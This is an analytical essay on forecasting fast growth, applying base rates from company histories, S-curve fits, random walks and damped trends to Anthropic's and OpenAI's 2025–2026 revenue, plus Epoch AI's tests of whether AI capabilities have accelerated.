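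A fair test also has to include new products that failed. Lilien and his colleagues warn that past adoption data come mostly from successes, so forecasts based on them are too optimistic. The same bias affects second-generation products, because people remember the ones that revived a market, and the ones nobody bought leave little trace in sales data.

Short-term forecasts are also safer when they rely on products already on sale. In March 2026, coding agents were on sale and their revenue was rising quickly, so a six-month forecast could reasonably count on them. If a six-month forecast depends on an unreleased product, the company has to finish it and customers have to take it up within those six months. Even if each has a 50% chance, independently of the other, the forecast has only a 25% chance of coming true.

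## How often does very fast growth last in software markets?

A forecaster who relied on the history of fast-growing companies would have expected Anthropic's growth to slow sharply in 2026, but it sped up until the summer. How useful that history is depends on which companies researchers included.

### Streaks of above-average growth

In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok followed American listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. They counted how many companies beat the median growth rate several years in a row. Half the companies beat the median in any given year, so if one year's growth had no bearing on the next, 3.1% (0.5⁵) would beat it five years in a row.

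| Years in a row above the median | Sales | Profit | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Five-year streaks in sales were twice as common as chance would predict, while streaks in profit were no more common than chance would predict. Chan and colleagues suggest that competition reduces unusually high profits, whereas a company can keep its sales growing by cutting prices or opening new stores.

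Even for sales, a good record only slightly improved a company's chances of beating the median again. Of the companies that had beaten it five years in a row, 63% did so in the sixth year. Median growth was also low, at about 11% a year, measured per share and with dividends reinvested. Technology and drug companies did somewhat better, with 8.5% beating the median five years in a row and 1.7% ten years in a row, but the median included slow-growing businesses such as utilities, which made it easier for them to beat.

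Counting streaks shows how long growth lasted, which an average growth rate can hide. A company that grows tenfold in one year and not at all in the next four averages 58% growth a year, although it grew in only one of the five.

### Size and time

In *The Base Rate Book*, Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016) of the bank Credit Suisse used average growth rates, but sorted companies by size. Their data cover the world's 1,000 most valuable listed companies in each year from 1950 to 2015. The table gives the share of companies whose sales grew by more than 45% a year on average, after inflation. Starting sales are in 2015 dollars.

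| Starting annual sales | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $700 million to $1.25 billion | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $3 billion to $4.5 billion | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| $7 billion to $12 billion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

How long the growth has to last matters even more than company size. A company with over $50 billion in sales is about two thirds less likely to grow 45% in a year than one with $3 billion. At the smaller size, 45% annual growth is 95% less likely over five years than over one.

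The top row is probably too optimistic for an ordinary small company, because a business with less than $325 million in sales can rank among the world's most valuable only if investors already expect a lot from it.

Mauboussin and colleagues applied their data to Tesla. In February 2015, Musk said he hoped to increase sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion. No company of that size had managed even 35% a year for ten years. As the base rate suggested, Tesla fell well short, with 2025 sales of about $95 billion compared with the $346 billion Musk's goal implied. Its sales still grew by about 28% a year after inflation, when only 0.7% of companies that size had exceeded 25%.

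### Software companies

Few software companies grow very large, even though they can serve new customers at little extra cost. McKinsey's *Grow fast or die slow*, published in 2014, covered about 3,000 software and internet companies from 1980 to 2012. Of these, 28% reached $100 million in annual revenue, 3% reached $1 billion and 0.6%, or 17 companies, reached $4 billion. McKinsey's 2015 update counted 19 of 3,197 companies above $4 billion.

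Most companies that reached one level did not reach the next. About 11% of those that reached $100 million went on to reach $1 billion, and 17 of the 96 that reached $1 billion (18%) went on to reach $4 billion.

McKinsey called companies "supergrowers" if they were growing by more than 60% a year when they reached $100 million in revenue. At 60% a year, a company grows from $100 million to $1 billion in about five years. But around 85% of supergrowers couldn't maintain their growth rates, and fewer than a quarter of those that slowed returned to their earlier rates.

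Fast early growth was still a good sign. Supergrowers were three times as likely to reach $1 billion as companies growing at 20% to 60%, and eight times as likely as slower ones. They made up a tenth of companies at the $100 million stage, so McKinsey's figures imply that between 28% and 52% of them reached $1 billion, compared with 11% of all companies at that stage.

These shares would be higher if every company had had time to grow. A company that started in 2010 had only two years to reach $1 billion before the data ended. McKinsey also counted only independent companies at the $4 billion mark, so the shares leave out some successful companies that were bought. YouTube, for example, had tiny revenue when Google bought it in 2006 and now earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

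### From $10 billion to $100 billion

OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2028. In October 2025, Epoch AI looked for precedents for this growth and found seven American companies in the past fifty years whose revenue had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade.

| Company | Years from $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
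| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |

The median growth rate was 1.3x a year. OpenAI planned to grow 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028.

Nvidia's eight-year total gives a misleading picture of how it grew. Nearly all the increase came in two years near the end, when revenue started from about $28 billion and more than doubled each year. Just before those two years, Nvidia was well behind the pace of the other six companies.

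Epoch AI found only two other American companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices soared. Revenue at both levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

The search may have missed some companies because it relied largely on AI models, with spot checks by hand. It also left out foreign companies at first. A later search abroad found ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which took only five years.

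Companies seem to be taking less time to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) reports that this took Microsoft 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14 and ByteDance 6, and calculates that the time has been falling by roughly 40% per decade. But part of this trend arises because the list includes only companies that have already reached $100 billion. ByteDance reached $1 billion in 2017, so it could appear on a list made in 2025 only if it took eight years or less. A company that reached $1 billion in the same year but needs twenty years to reach $100 billion won't appear until 2037.

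### Four consumer products

Consumer products can gain users much faster than companies gain revenue. According to *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users, TikTok took nine, and Instagram took 28. But products that started similarly fast later fared very differently.

Zoom, the video-meeting service, had 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020, when much of the world was working from home. Someone who joined three meetings in a day counted three times. Zoom's revenue rose from $623 million in the year to January 2020 to $2.65 billion the next year and $4.1 billion the year after. Growth then almost stopped, and revenue in the year to January 2025 was $4.7 billion. Zoom kept nearly all its pandemic gains, but a forecast that extrapolated its 2020 growth would have been far too high.

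Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations, lost much more. It went from 600,000 users in December 2020 to 10 million weekly users in February 2021. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded it 9.6 million times that February, 2.7 million times in March and about 900,000 times in April. That April, investors valued the company at $4 billion. Two years later it laid off more than half its staff.

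Threads also lost most of its early users within weeks, then recovered. It had just under 100 million monthly users in October 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 400 million a year later. Meta could promote it to Instagram's users, an advantage that Clubhouse lacked.

Investors valued Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, at $1 billion in 2023, and it had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of its 2023 valuation.

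Four famous products aren't enough to estimate a base rate, but they show that "lasting" can mean either that growth continues or that a product keeps the level it reached. Zoom stayed at the higher level it had reached after its growth ended, while Clubhouse stopped growing and then fell back.

### Which past cases are comparable?

Narrowing a reference class makes its cases more like the company in question but leaves fewer of them. Mauboussin and colleagues favour starting with a large, unbiased group and giving more weight to the cases most similar to the company.

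Without a group of similar cases for comparison, people tend to assume that their own case is special. *The Base Rate Book* describes an experiment in which private equity investors estimated the return on a current deal at almost 30%, but recalled returns of about 20% on similar past deals. When given a chance to revise, over 80% of those who had been more optimistic about the current deal lowered their estimates.

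Most studies cover only listed companies, so they leave out ByteDance, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all grew past $10 billion while private. Companies that fail or merge also drop out of the data partway through. About half of all listed companies disappear within ten years of listing, so a ten-year growth rate describes only those that remain.

Chan and colleagues checked how much these disappearances matter. Among companies that lasted at least ten years, 6.6% beat the median for sales growth in each of the first five years. Among those that lasted five years but not ten, 4.5% did. Leaving out companies that disappear makes long streaks look more common than they are, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

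Takeovers also inflate the figures. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) notes that most of the companies with the fastest sales growth on record achieved it by buying other companies. A company that merges with a rival of equal size doubles its sales without finding any new customers.

Growth is hardest to forecast when it has no precedent. Mauboussin and Callahan examined OpenAI's projection that its sales would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. In their 18,897 five-year records of American companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales, no company had grown that fast. But a forecaster who starts with a probability of zero can never raise it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability by a factor based on the new evidence.

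When none of N cases succeeded, a common approach is to assume that the probability of success is at most 3/N. For 18,897 cases, that limit is 0.016%. The true uncertainty is larger, since the records overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. Using the number of companies as N gives a limit of 0.13%, about eight times as high.

It is also a mistake to assume that growth rates follow a bell curve. Mauboussin and Callahan point out that one company in a thousand had grown by 55% to 60% a year, several hundred times as many as a bell curve would produce. Given this group's average of 7.0% a year and standard deviation of 10.6 points, a bell curve would put OpenAI's projection about 9.5 standard deviations above average, which would make it in effect impossible.

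OpenAI's results since then have made the projection less far-fetched. The company needs to grow by about 50% a year from a run rate of $50 billion in late 2026 to take in $145 billion in 2029. In *The Base Rate Book*, 0.3% of companies with more than $25 billion in sales grew by over 45% a year for three years. The projection still looks very unlikely on that basis, but it now has precedents.

### What would base rates have predicted for Anthropic?

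Anthropic recognized about $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The total for 2026 had reached $33.3 billion by the end of September.

The table applies the growth of several reference classes to the $4.6 billion.

| Reference class | Number of cases | Implied revenue in 2026 |
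|---|---|---|
| Companies with $3 billion to $4.5 billion in sales, in 2015 dollars (median) | Thousands | about $5 billion |
| Companies that went from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade (median) | 7 | $6 billion |
| Companies that went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years | 4 | about $10 billion or more |
| OpenAI, from 2024 to 2025 | 1 | $16 billion |
| Actual result, first nine months | – | $33.3 billion |

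All four were much too low, though the errors were smaller for narrower classes. That pattern would have been little help in January 2026, because the narrow classes also included companies whose fast growth did not last. The four companies in the third row, which Epoch AI also identified, were Google, Uber, Cheniere and Moderna. Moderna's sales rose about 23-fold in 2021 with its Covid vaccine, barely grew in 2022 and fell by nearly two thirds in 2023.

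The choice of size class hardly affects the result. The estimated chance of growth above 45% is between 3% and 4% whether one uses Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or its higher run rate at the end of the year, with or without an adjustment for inflation.

In the broadest class, companies of Anthropic's size, 80% had one-year growth between about −8% and +26%, which implies $4.2 billion to $5.8 billion for Anthropic. The actual result will be roughly ten times that. Base rates don't always give wide ranges, and this one was narrow because most companies with several billion dollars in sales are mature businesses.

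Forecasters can also combine the base rate with a company's own record. Mauboussin and colleagues give a formula for estimating skill that works for growth as well:

forecast = average + s × (last result − average)

The shrinkage factor, s, ranges from 0, where the forecast ignores last year's result, to 1, where the forecast repeats it. Chan and colleagues found that 28.8% of companies in their data beat the median for sales growth two years in a row. If growth ranks behave like those of two correlated normal variables, this implies a correlation of about 0.24 between one year and the next, which suggests a similar value for s.

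The table applies this formula to Anthropic's run rate, which rose ninefold in 2025 to $9 billion. The calculation uses the logarithm of growth, because growth compounds, and assumes average growth of 5%.

| Shrinkage factor | Forecast growth in 2026 | Run rate at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 times | $9.5 billion |
| 0.24 | 1.8 times | $16 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.1 times | $28 billion |
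| 1 | 9 times | $81 billion |

Anthropic had already reached the $81 billion in the last row by the end of October, so giving any weight to other companies made the forecast worse.

### Does the miss discredit base rates?

One could object that Anthropic is one of the exceptions that any base rate allows for. If 4% of companies grow by more than 45%, a forecaster who gives each of 100 companies a 4% chance of doing so should expect about four to succeed, and people will hear mainly about those four. On this view, Anthropic's growth alone can't show whether the method is reliable.

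That defence also holds within AI. According to You and Bye, every other company that mainly develops AI models, such as Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Someone who assumed in 2023 that most such companies would stay small would have been right about nearly all of them.

But it doesn't fully excuse the forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew at rates with almost no precedent for their size, in the same market and at the same time. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, so Anthropic wasn't simply taking OpenAI's customers. This market differed in some way from those in the historical data, and after two years of very fast growth, forecasters already had reason to suspect this by January 2026.

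Some evidence also set Anthropic apart from Gilead, which depended on one drug, and Cheniere, which depended on one commodity. Tully reports that the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Many of them were probably existing customers who spent more, but thousands of large buyers are less likely to leave at once than a gas shortage is to end.

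The error was to treat one reference class as certain. A forecaster in January 2026 could not have known whether Anthropic would grow like a typical large company, like OpenAI a year earlier or as it had in 2025. To cover all three possibilities, a forecast for its run rate at the end of 2026 had to range from about $9 billion to more than $80 billion. Even a range that wide would have given a supplier of computing power reason not to plan only for $16 billion.

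Forecasters seldom give ranges that wide. Mauboussin and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts of three-year sales growth for large companies had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for actual growth rates since 1950. They also cite a study in which finance chiefs gave ranges for the stock market that they were 80% sure of, but the ranges were right only a third of the time.

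FutureSearch did better with OpenAI. In May 2025 it forecast annualized revenue of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion, and called this range "extraordinarily wide". OpenAI's revenue passed the central estimate by August 2026, almost a year early, and at $50 billion is still inside the interval.

None of this makes Anthropic's growth in 2026 good evidence that it will keep growing fast. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, Anthropic will take in about $50 billion this year. Even if its revenue then fell by a third by 2030, its growth since 2025 would still average more than 45% a year after inflation, a rate that only 0.2% of companies its size had reached.

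## Can early data show where growth will stop?

Besides using base rates from other companies, a forecaster can fit an S-curve to a company's own figures and read off the ceiling. This method works worst early in a company's growth, when people most want to use it, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential curve.

### Why a distant ceiling is hard to see

On a logistic curve, a quantity x grows at the rate

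r(1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when x is tiny. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth. If r is 10% a month, a service takes about two years to go from 1% of its ceiling to 10%, and its growth rate falls only from 9.9% to 9.0% a month in that time.

Suppose the ceiling is 10 million users. The service grows 9.5% a month when it has 500,000 users and 9.0% when it has a million. If an analyst measures growth rates g₁ and g₂ at sizes x₁ and x₂, the ceiling is

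K = (g₁x₂ − g₂x₁) / (g₁ − g₂)

The correct figures give 10 million. The table shows the result if the analyst gets the second growth rate slightly wrong.

| Second growth rate as measured | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 8.5% | 5.3 million |
| 8.8% | 7.3 million |
| 9.0% (correct) | 10 million |
| 9.2% | 16 million |
| 9.4% | 48 million |
| 9.5% or more | none |

A half-point error can nearly halve the estimated ceiling or, in the other direction, remove it entirely. Monthly growth rates vary by much more than half a point. Anthropic's run rate, for example, grew about 4.5% a month in August and September 2026 and 14% in October. Averaging over more months reduces this noise, but slowly. Even if monthly growth varied by just 2 points around the curve, the difference between two six-month averages would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, more than twice the half-point change the analyst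 is looking for.

Growth can also slow in different ways as it nears a ceiling. *Statistical analysis of the impact of environmental temperature*, a paper on the spread of COVID-19, uses a more general curve with the growth rate r(1 − (x/K)^b). At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by 32% if b is 0.5 but by only 1% if b is 2. So even an analyst who measured a slowdown perfectly could not calculate the ceiling from it without knowing b.

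This may not matter for a short forecast. The service with a million users will grow by about 65% over the next six months, and an analyst who ignored the ceiling and extended the current 9% a month would forecast 68%. The error is much larger when growth is very fast. A service that would triple every quarter if it had no ceiling grows fivefold in six months as it goes from a tenth of its ceiling to half. Extending its initial growth rate would give about sevenfold growth.

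### Estimated ceilings tend to be too low

In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien fitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations and tracked how the estimates changed as they added later observations. When the number of adopters so far rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling on adopters rose by about 5% and the estimated strength of word of mouth fell by about 10%. They also noted that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data.

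A poorly chosen model can't fully explain the drift in the estimates. Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data for which the Bass model was exactly right, and the estimates drifted by about the same amount. Under conditions typical of marketing, the estimated market could be 20% too small. When they fitted more flexible models to data on six innovations, the drift got worse.

The twelve-week average share of American businesses using AI rose by 30% between January and early October 2026. If the same pattern held, an analyst who put the ceiling at 40% in January would have put it at about 46% in October, even if the true ceiling hadn't moved.

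Estimates of the ceiling become more reliable as the data cover more of the curve. For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.) But an analyst can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. With 25% of American businesses using AI, adoption is halfway to a ceiling of 50% but little more than a quarter of the way to one of 90%.

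In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 curves to historical data, and warned that all fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. He compensated by fitting each curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. This was within the expected error, as he pointed out, but it shows how wide that error is even for a well-documented series.

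A forecast can depend more on which data a curve is fitted to than on how it is fitted. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the second and thought Microsoft's market might be about half full, which would put annual revenue near its peak. Microsoft's annual revenue rose from $51 billion in its 2007 financial year to $282 billion in 2025, more than tripling after inflation. He had allowed for an exception if Microsoft underwent "a major change", and its move into cloud computing was arguably one. But that exception made the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

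An early forecast of the COVID-19 epidemic went wrong in a similar way. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* fitted a flexible S-curve to the first wave and forecast a final total of 1.76 million American cases. Cases were expected to reach 90% of that total on May 30, 2020, and 99.99% on October 15. The forecast for May 30 was only about a tenth too low, but by October 15 the United States had reported about 8 million cases, and the number was still rising. The paper had warned that predictions from limited early data are "often futile and misleading". Lockdowns had slowed the spring wave, so the curve may have described that wave fairly well, but the ceiling rose when people's behaviour changed.

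### Forecasts that need no ceiling

The simplest alternative is to assume that the long-run growth rate will continue. This will eventually be wrong, but over six or twelve months it may cause smaller errors than a badly estimated ceiling. The forecaster then needs to know how large an error to expect.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled the costs of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each period by a constant amount plus a random shock. To forecast it, they started from the latest value and added the average change over the past m periods, once for each period ahead.

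The error has two sources. If each shock has a standard deviation of s, the shocks over the next h periods add a variance of s²h. The forecaster has also estimated the average change from only m periods, so that estimate has a variance of s²/m. The same mistake repeats in every period of the forecast, which multiplies its variance by h². The total, in the simplest version without correlated shocks, is

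s²(h + h²/m)

At first, the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, h. Once h is larger than m, uncertainty about the trend causes most of the error, which then grows almost in proportion to h. The table shows the size of a one-standard-deviation error, assuming monthly shocks of about 10%. A factor of 1.5 means the result is 1.5 times the forecast or the forecast is 1.5 times the result.

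| Months of past growth used | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.53 | 2.17 | 3.07 |
| 12 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 1.96 |
| 36 | 1.30 | 1.49 | 1.68 |

Forecasting from three months of data instead of three years makes a moderate difference six months ahead and a huge one eighteen months ahead. But the table is based on a constant underlying growth rate. If the rate changed a year ago, three years of data will mostly reflect the old trend.

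A forecaster with few data points also has to estimate s. According to a follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), squared errors will on average be (m − 1)/(m − 3) times as large as the estimated s implies, where m is the number of past growth rates. This ratio is about 1.2 with twelve growth rates and 2 with five, and it has no finite value with three.

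Farmer and Lafond tested their theory by making forecasts from past data and comparing them with actual outcomes. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and how far ahead it was forecast, the errors followed nearly the same distribution across technologies. The follow-up also tested Wright's law, under which costs fall with cumulative production instead of time. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the time-based method, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. This evidence is about costs, though, and a company's revenue can also change because a rival releases a better product.

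Another approach assumes that growth will fade without specifying a ceiling. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published the damped trend in 1985. It keeps a running estimate of the current level and of the trend, meaning the change per period, and updates both as each new value y arrives:

level = α × y + (1 − α) × (previous level + φ × previous trend)

trend = β × (level − previous level) + (1 − β) × φ × previous trend

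Here α and β, both between 0 and 1, determine how strongly the method reacts to new data. The forecast for h periods ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

The damping factor φ also lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the trend continues at its full rate, and at 0 the forecast is "no change". For exponential growth, the forecaster applies the method to the logarithms of the data. With φ at 0.8, growth of 10% a month slows to roughly 8% in the first month of the forecast, 6.4% in the second and 5.1% in the third.

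Damped trends have a good record in forecasting competitions. Gardner and McKenzie tested their damped-trend method on 1,001 series from a competition run by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, and it beat methods that extend a straight line, especially at longer horizons. In Makridakis's M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, a damped trend had an average percentage error of 12.7%. The same method without damping had an error of 13.8%, slightly worse than the 13.6% of a seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast. The winner, which combined this type of method with a neural network, had an error of 11.4%.

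Extending the trend without damping it therefore did worse than assuming no growth, which is a strong reason to distrust recent growth rates in general. But probably few of those series resembled an AI company whose revenue triples in a quarter.

### A six-month forecast from April 2026

On April 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the first-quarter growth at an annualised 81 times, or a tripling every quarter. He doubted that it could continue, because there wasn't enough computing power available. He thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic would return to its longer trend of 10 times a year or slow to a rate more like OpenAI's, which Epoch AI had put at 3.4 times a year.

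The table shows the forecast under each assumption for six months later and for October 31. The damped trends start from the first quarter's pace. The random walk uses the five quarters since the end of 2024, when Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion.

| Method | Forecast for October 6 | Forecast for October 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| OpenAI's pace, 3.4 times a year | $55 billion | $60 billion |
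| Damped trend, φ = 0.7 a month | $64 billion | $65 billion |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 a month | $88 billion | $94 billion |
| Longer trend, 10 times a year | $95 billion | $111 billion |
| Random walk with drift | $117 billion | $141 billion |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 a month | $140 billion | $163 billion |
| First quarter's pace, 81 times a year | $270 billion | $366 billion |
| Actual run rate | about $73 billion | about $81 billion |

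The result for October 6 assumes steady growth during October from the $71 billion Ehsan calculated for the end of September. Over the six months to that date, the run rate grew at a rate of about 6 times a year, between the two rates Todd had in mind.

Extending the first quarter's pace was by far the worst method, giving a forecast almost four times too high after six months. Assuming no change gave a forecast that was too low by more than half. The forecast from the longer trend was 30% too high, and the one from OpenAI's pace was about 25% too low. Both were useful, even though Anthropic followed neither path.

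The damped trend came closest, but only with a well-chosen φ. With φ at 0.7, its forecast for October 6 was 12% too low, and with φ at 0.9 it was nearly twice the actual figure. For October 31, 0.8 was slightly closer than 0.7. A value of about 0.75 would have fit the actual figures on both dates, but nobody could have known that in April. In their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98. Values in that range give forecasts for October 6 of $88 billion to $233 billion, all too high.

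The starting trend matters as much as φ. If the forecaster damps the longer trend of 10 times a year instead, φ = 0.9 gives $67 billion for October 6 and φ = 0.95 gives $79 billion, both within 10% of the result. Using the longer trend seems more sensible because the method normally smooths the trend over several periods and a single quarter provides very little data, although this choice is also easier to prefer once the result is known.

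A damped trend also levels off, at a point that depends on φ. If growth starts at the first quarter's pace, the run rate would never pass about $71 billion with φ = 0.7, or about $810 billion with φ = 0.9. The lower forecast from Cape Fear Advisors, in which growth falls by two thirds each quarter, is roughly a damped trend with a monthly φ of 0.7. A forecaster who uses a damped trend instead of an S-curve therefore has to guess how quickly growth fades rather than where the ceiling is.

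The random walk's central forecast was poor. If growth was even during 2025, its 80% interval for October 6 runs from about $55 billion to $250 billion. The result fell inside that interval, which is unsurprising given its width. A much narrower interval would have been overconfident, because the forecast was based on five quarters of data, one of them very different from the others.

Checking the forecasts after a month or two would not have helped much. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May. Growth at the first quarter's pace would have reached that level around May 13, while the damped trend with φ = 0.7 would have reached only $45 billion by the end of the month. Someone comparing the two that May would have favoured the first-quarter pace, which gave a forecast almost four times too high by October. Growth stayed very fast for several weeks, slowed in late summer and picked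 up again in October, whereas the damped trend assumes that it fades smoothly.

This one case shows how badly a forecast can fail if it extends a record quarter. It can't show that damping generally works best for AI revenue, because the forecast started right after Anthropic's fastest reported growth of that year, when a slowdown was especially likely. Damping would have made a forecast from the end of 2025, three months earlier, worse. Continuing 2025's ninefold growth gave $16 billion for April 6, damping it with φ = 0.8 gave $13 billion, and the actual figure was more than $30 billion. A fair comparison would need many companies and starting dates, and forecasters would have to fix φ before seeing the results.

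The same figures show how an estimated ceiling can be too low. If a logistic curve starts at $30 billion in April, growing at the first quarter's pace, and reaches $73 billion on October 6, it levels off at about $76 billion. Anthropic's run rate was above $76 billion by the end of October.

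## How can a new trend be told from a temporary jump?

When a result lands far above its trend line, it may be a measurement error, a one-time jump to a higher level or the start of faster growth. Suppose a capability index gains 15 points a year and a new model scores 4 points above the line. If the score was a measurement error, the next models will fall back to the old line. If progress jumped once, they will stay 4 points above it. If the growth rate has also doubled, they will be about 5 points above it after a month and 19 points above it after a year. So a month is too short to tell a jump from a new trend, unless the scores are accurate to about a point.

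### Testing curves on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 16, 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

Different models had taken different mathematics tests, so Epoch AI needed a common scale. It assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

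1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the answers at once gives every model an ability score, even if no two models took the same set of questions. Epoch AI scaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150.

It then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning steady progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. A third could bend once, wherever the data best supported it. The other five accelerated continuously, ranging from a line with a slight upturn to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

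A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI therefore tested how well each curve predicted later results. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and used them to predict all later ones. It then added one more result, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. A curve that had only fitted noise in the earlier results would predict the later ones poorly.

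Epoch AI compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each fit. It had chosen six months in advance, so it couldn't pick whichever period gave the most striking answer. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies can release models more often without improving them any faster. Finally, it removed individual results, or blocks of them, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

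Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so this was both a jump and a new trend. On any single measure, several of the continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well. These curves and the two lines may give similar forecasts for the next six months, but a hyperbola would give very different forecasts for a few years ahead.

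The winning curve relied on hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so nobody fitting curves that June would have thought to draw a separate line for such models. The label "reasoning model" is also imprecise. Companies began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) at about the same time, and the study can't separate these causes.

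A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, showing no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is well suited to such tasks, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

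The acceleration that Epoch AI found dates from 2024. It was already part of the trend when Yang spoke in March 2026, so it can't support his claim that something new was about to happen.

### One line or two

Epoch AI used a simpler test in *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), choosing between one exponential curve and two that join at a break. On a logarithmic scale, these are a straight line and a line with one bend.

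The bent line always fits at least as well, so the test has to charge it for its extra freedom. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this. For n data points with normally distributed errors, it is

n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the sum of the squared errors, k is the number of values the analyst has to estimate, and n is the number of data points. The analyst chooses the line with the lower total. A bent line needs two extra values, the date of the break and the second growth rate, which add 2 × ln(n) to its total. With 12 data points, its total is lower only if it cuts RSS by more than 34%. The threshold is 45% with 6 points and 15% with 48.

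For OpenAI, the test put a break in revenue growth at the end of 2023. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8 times a year from March 2023 until then, and 3.2 times a year from then until August 2025. Extending the first rate from the $2 billion of December 2023 would have given a forecast of about $128 billion for August 2025, roughly ten times the actual $13 billion.

After one month the two rates differ by 13%, a gap that rounding and errors in leaked figures could easily hide. After six months they differ by a factor of two, which is easy to see. A six-month forecast made right at the break would therefore have failed before the data clearly showed the change.

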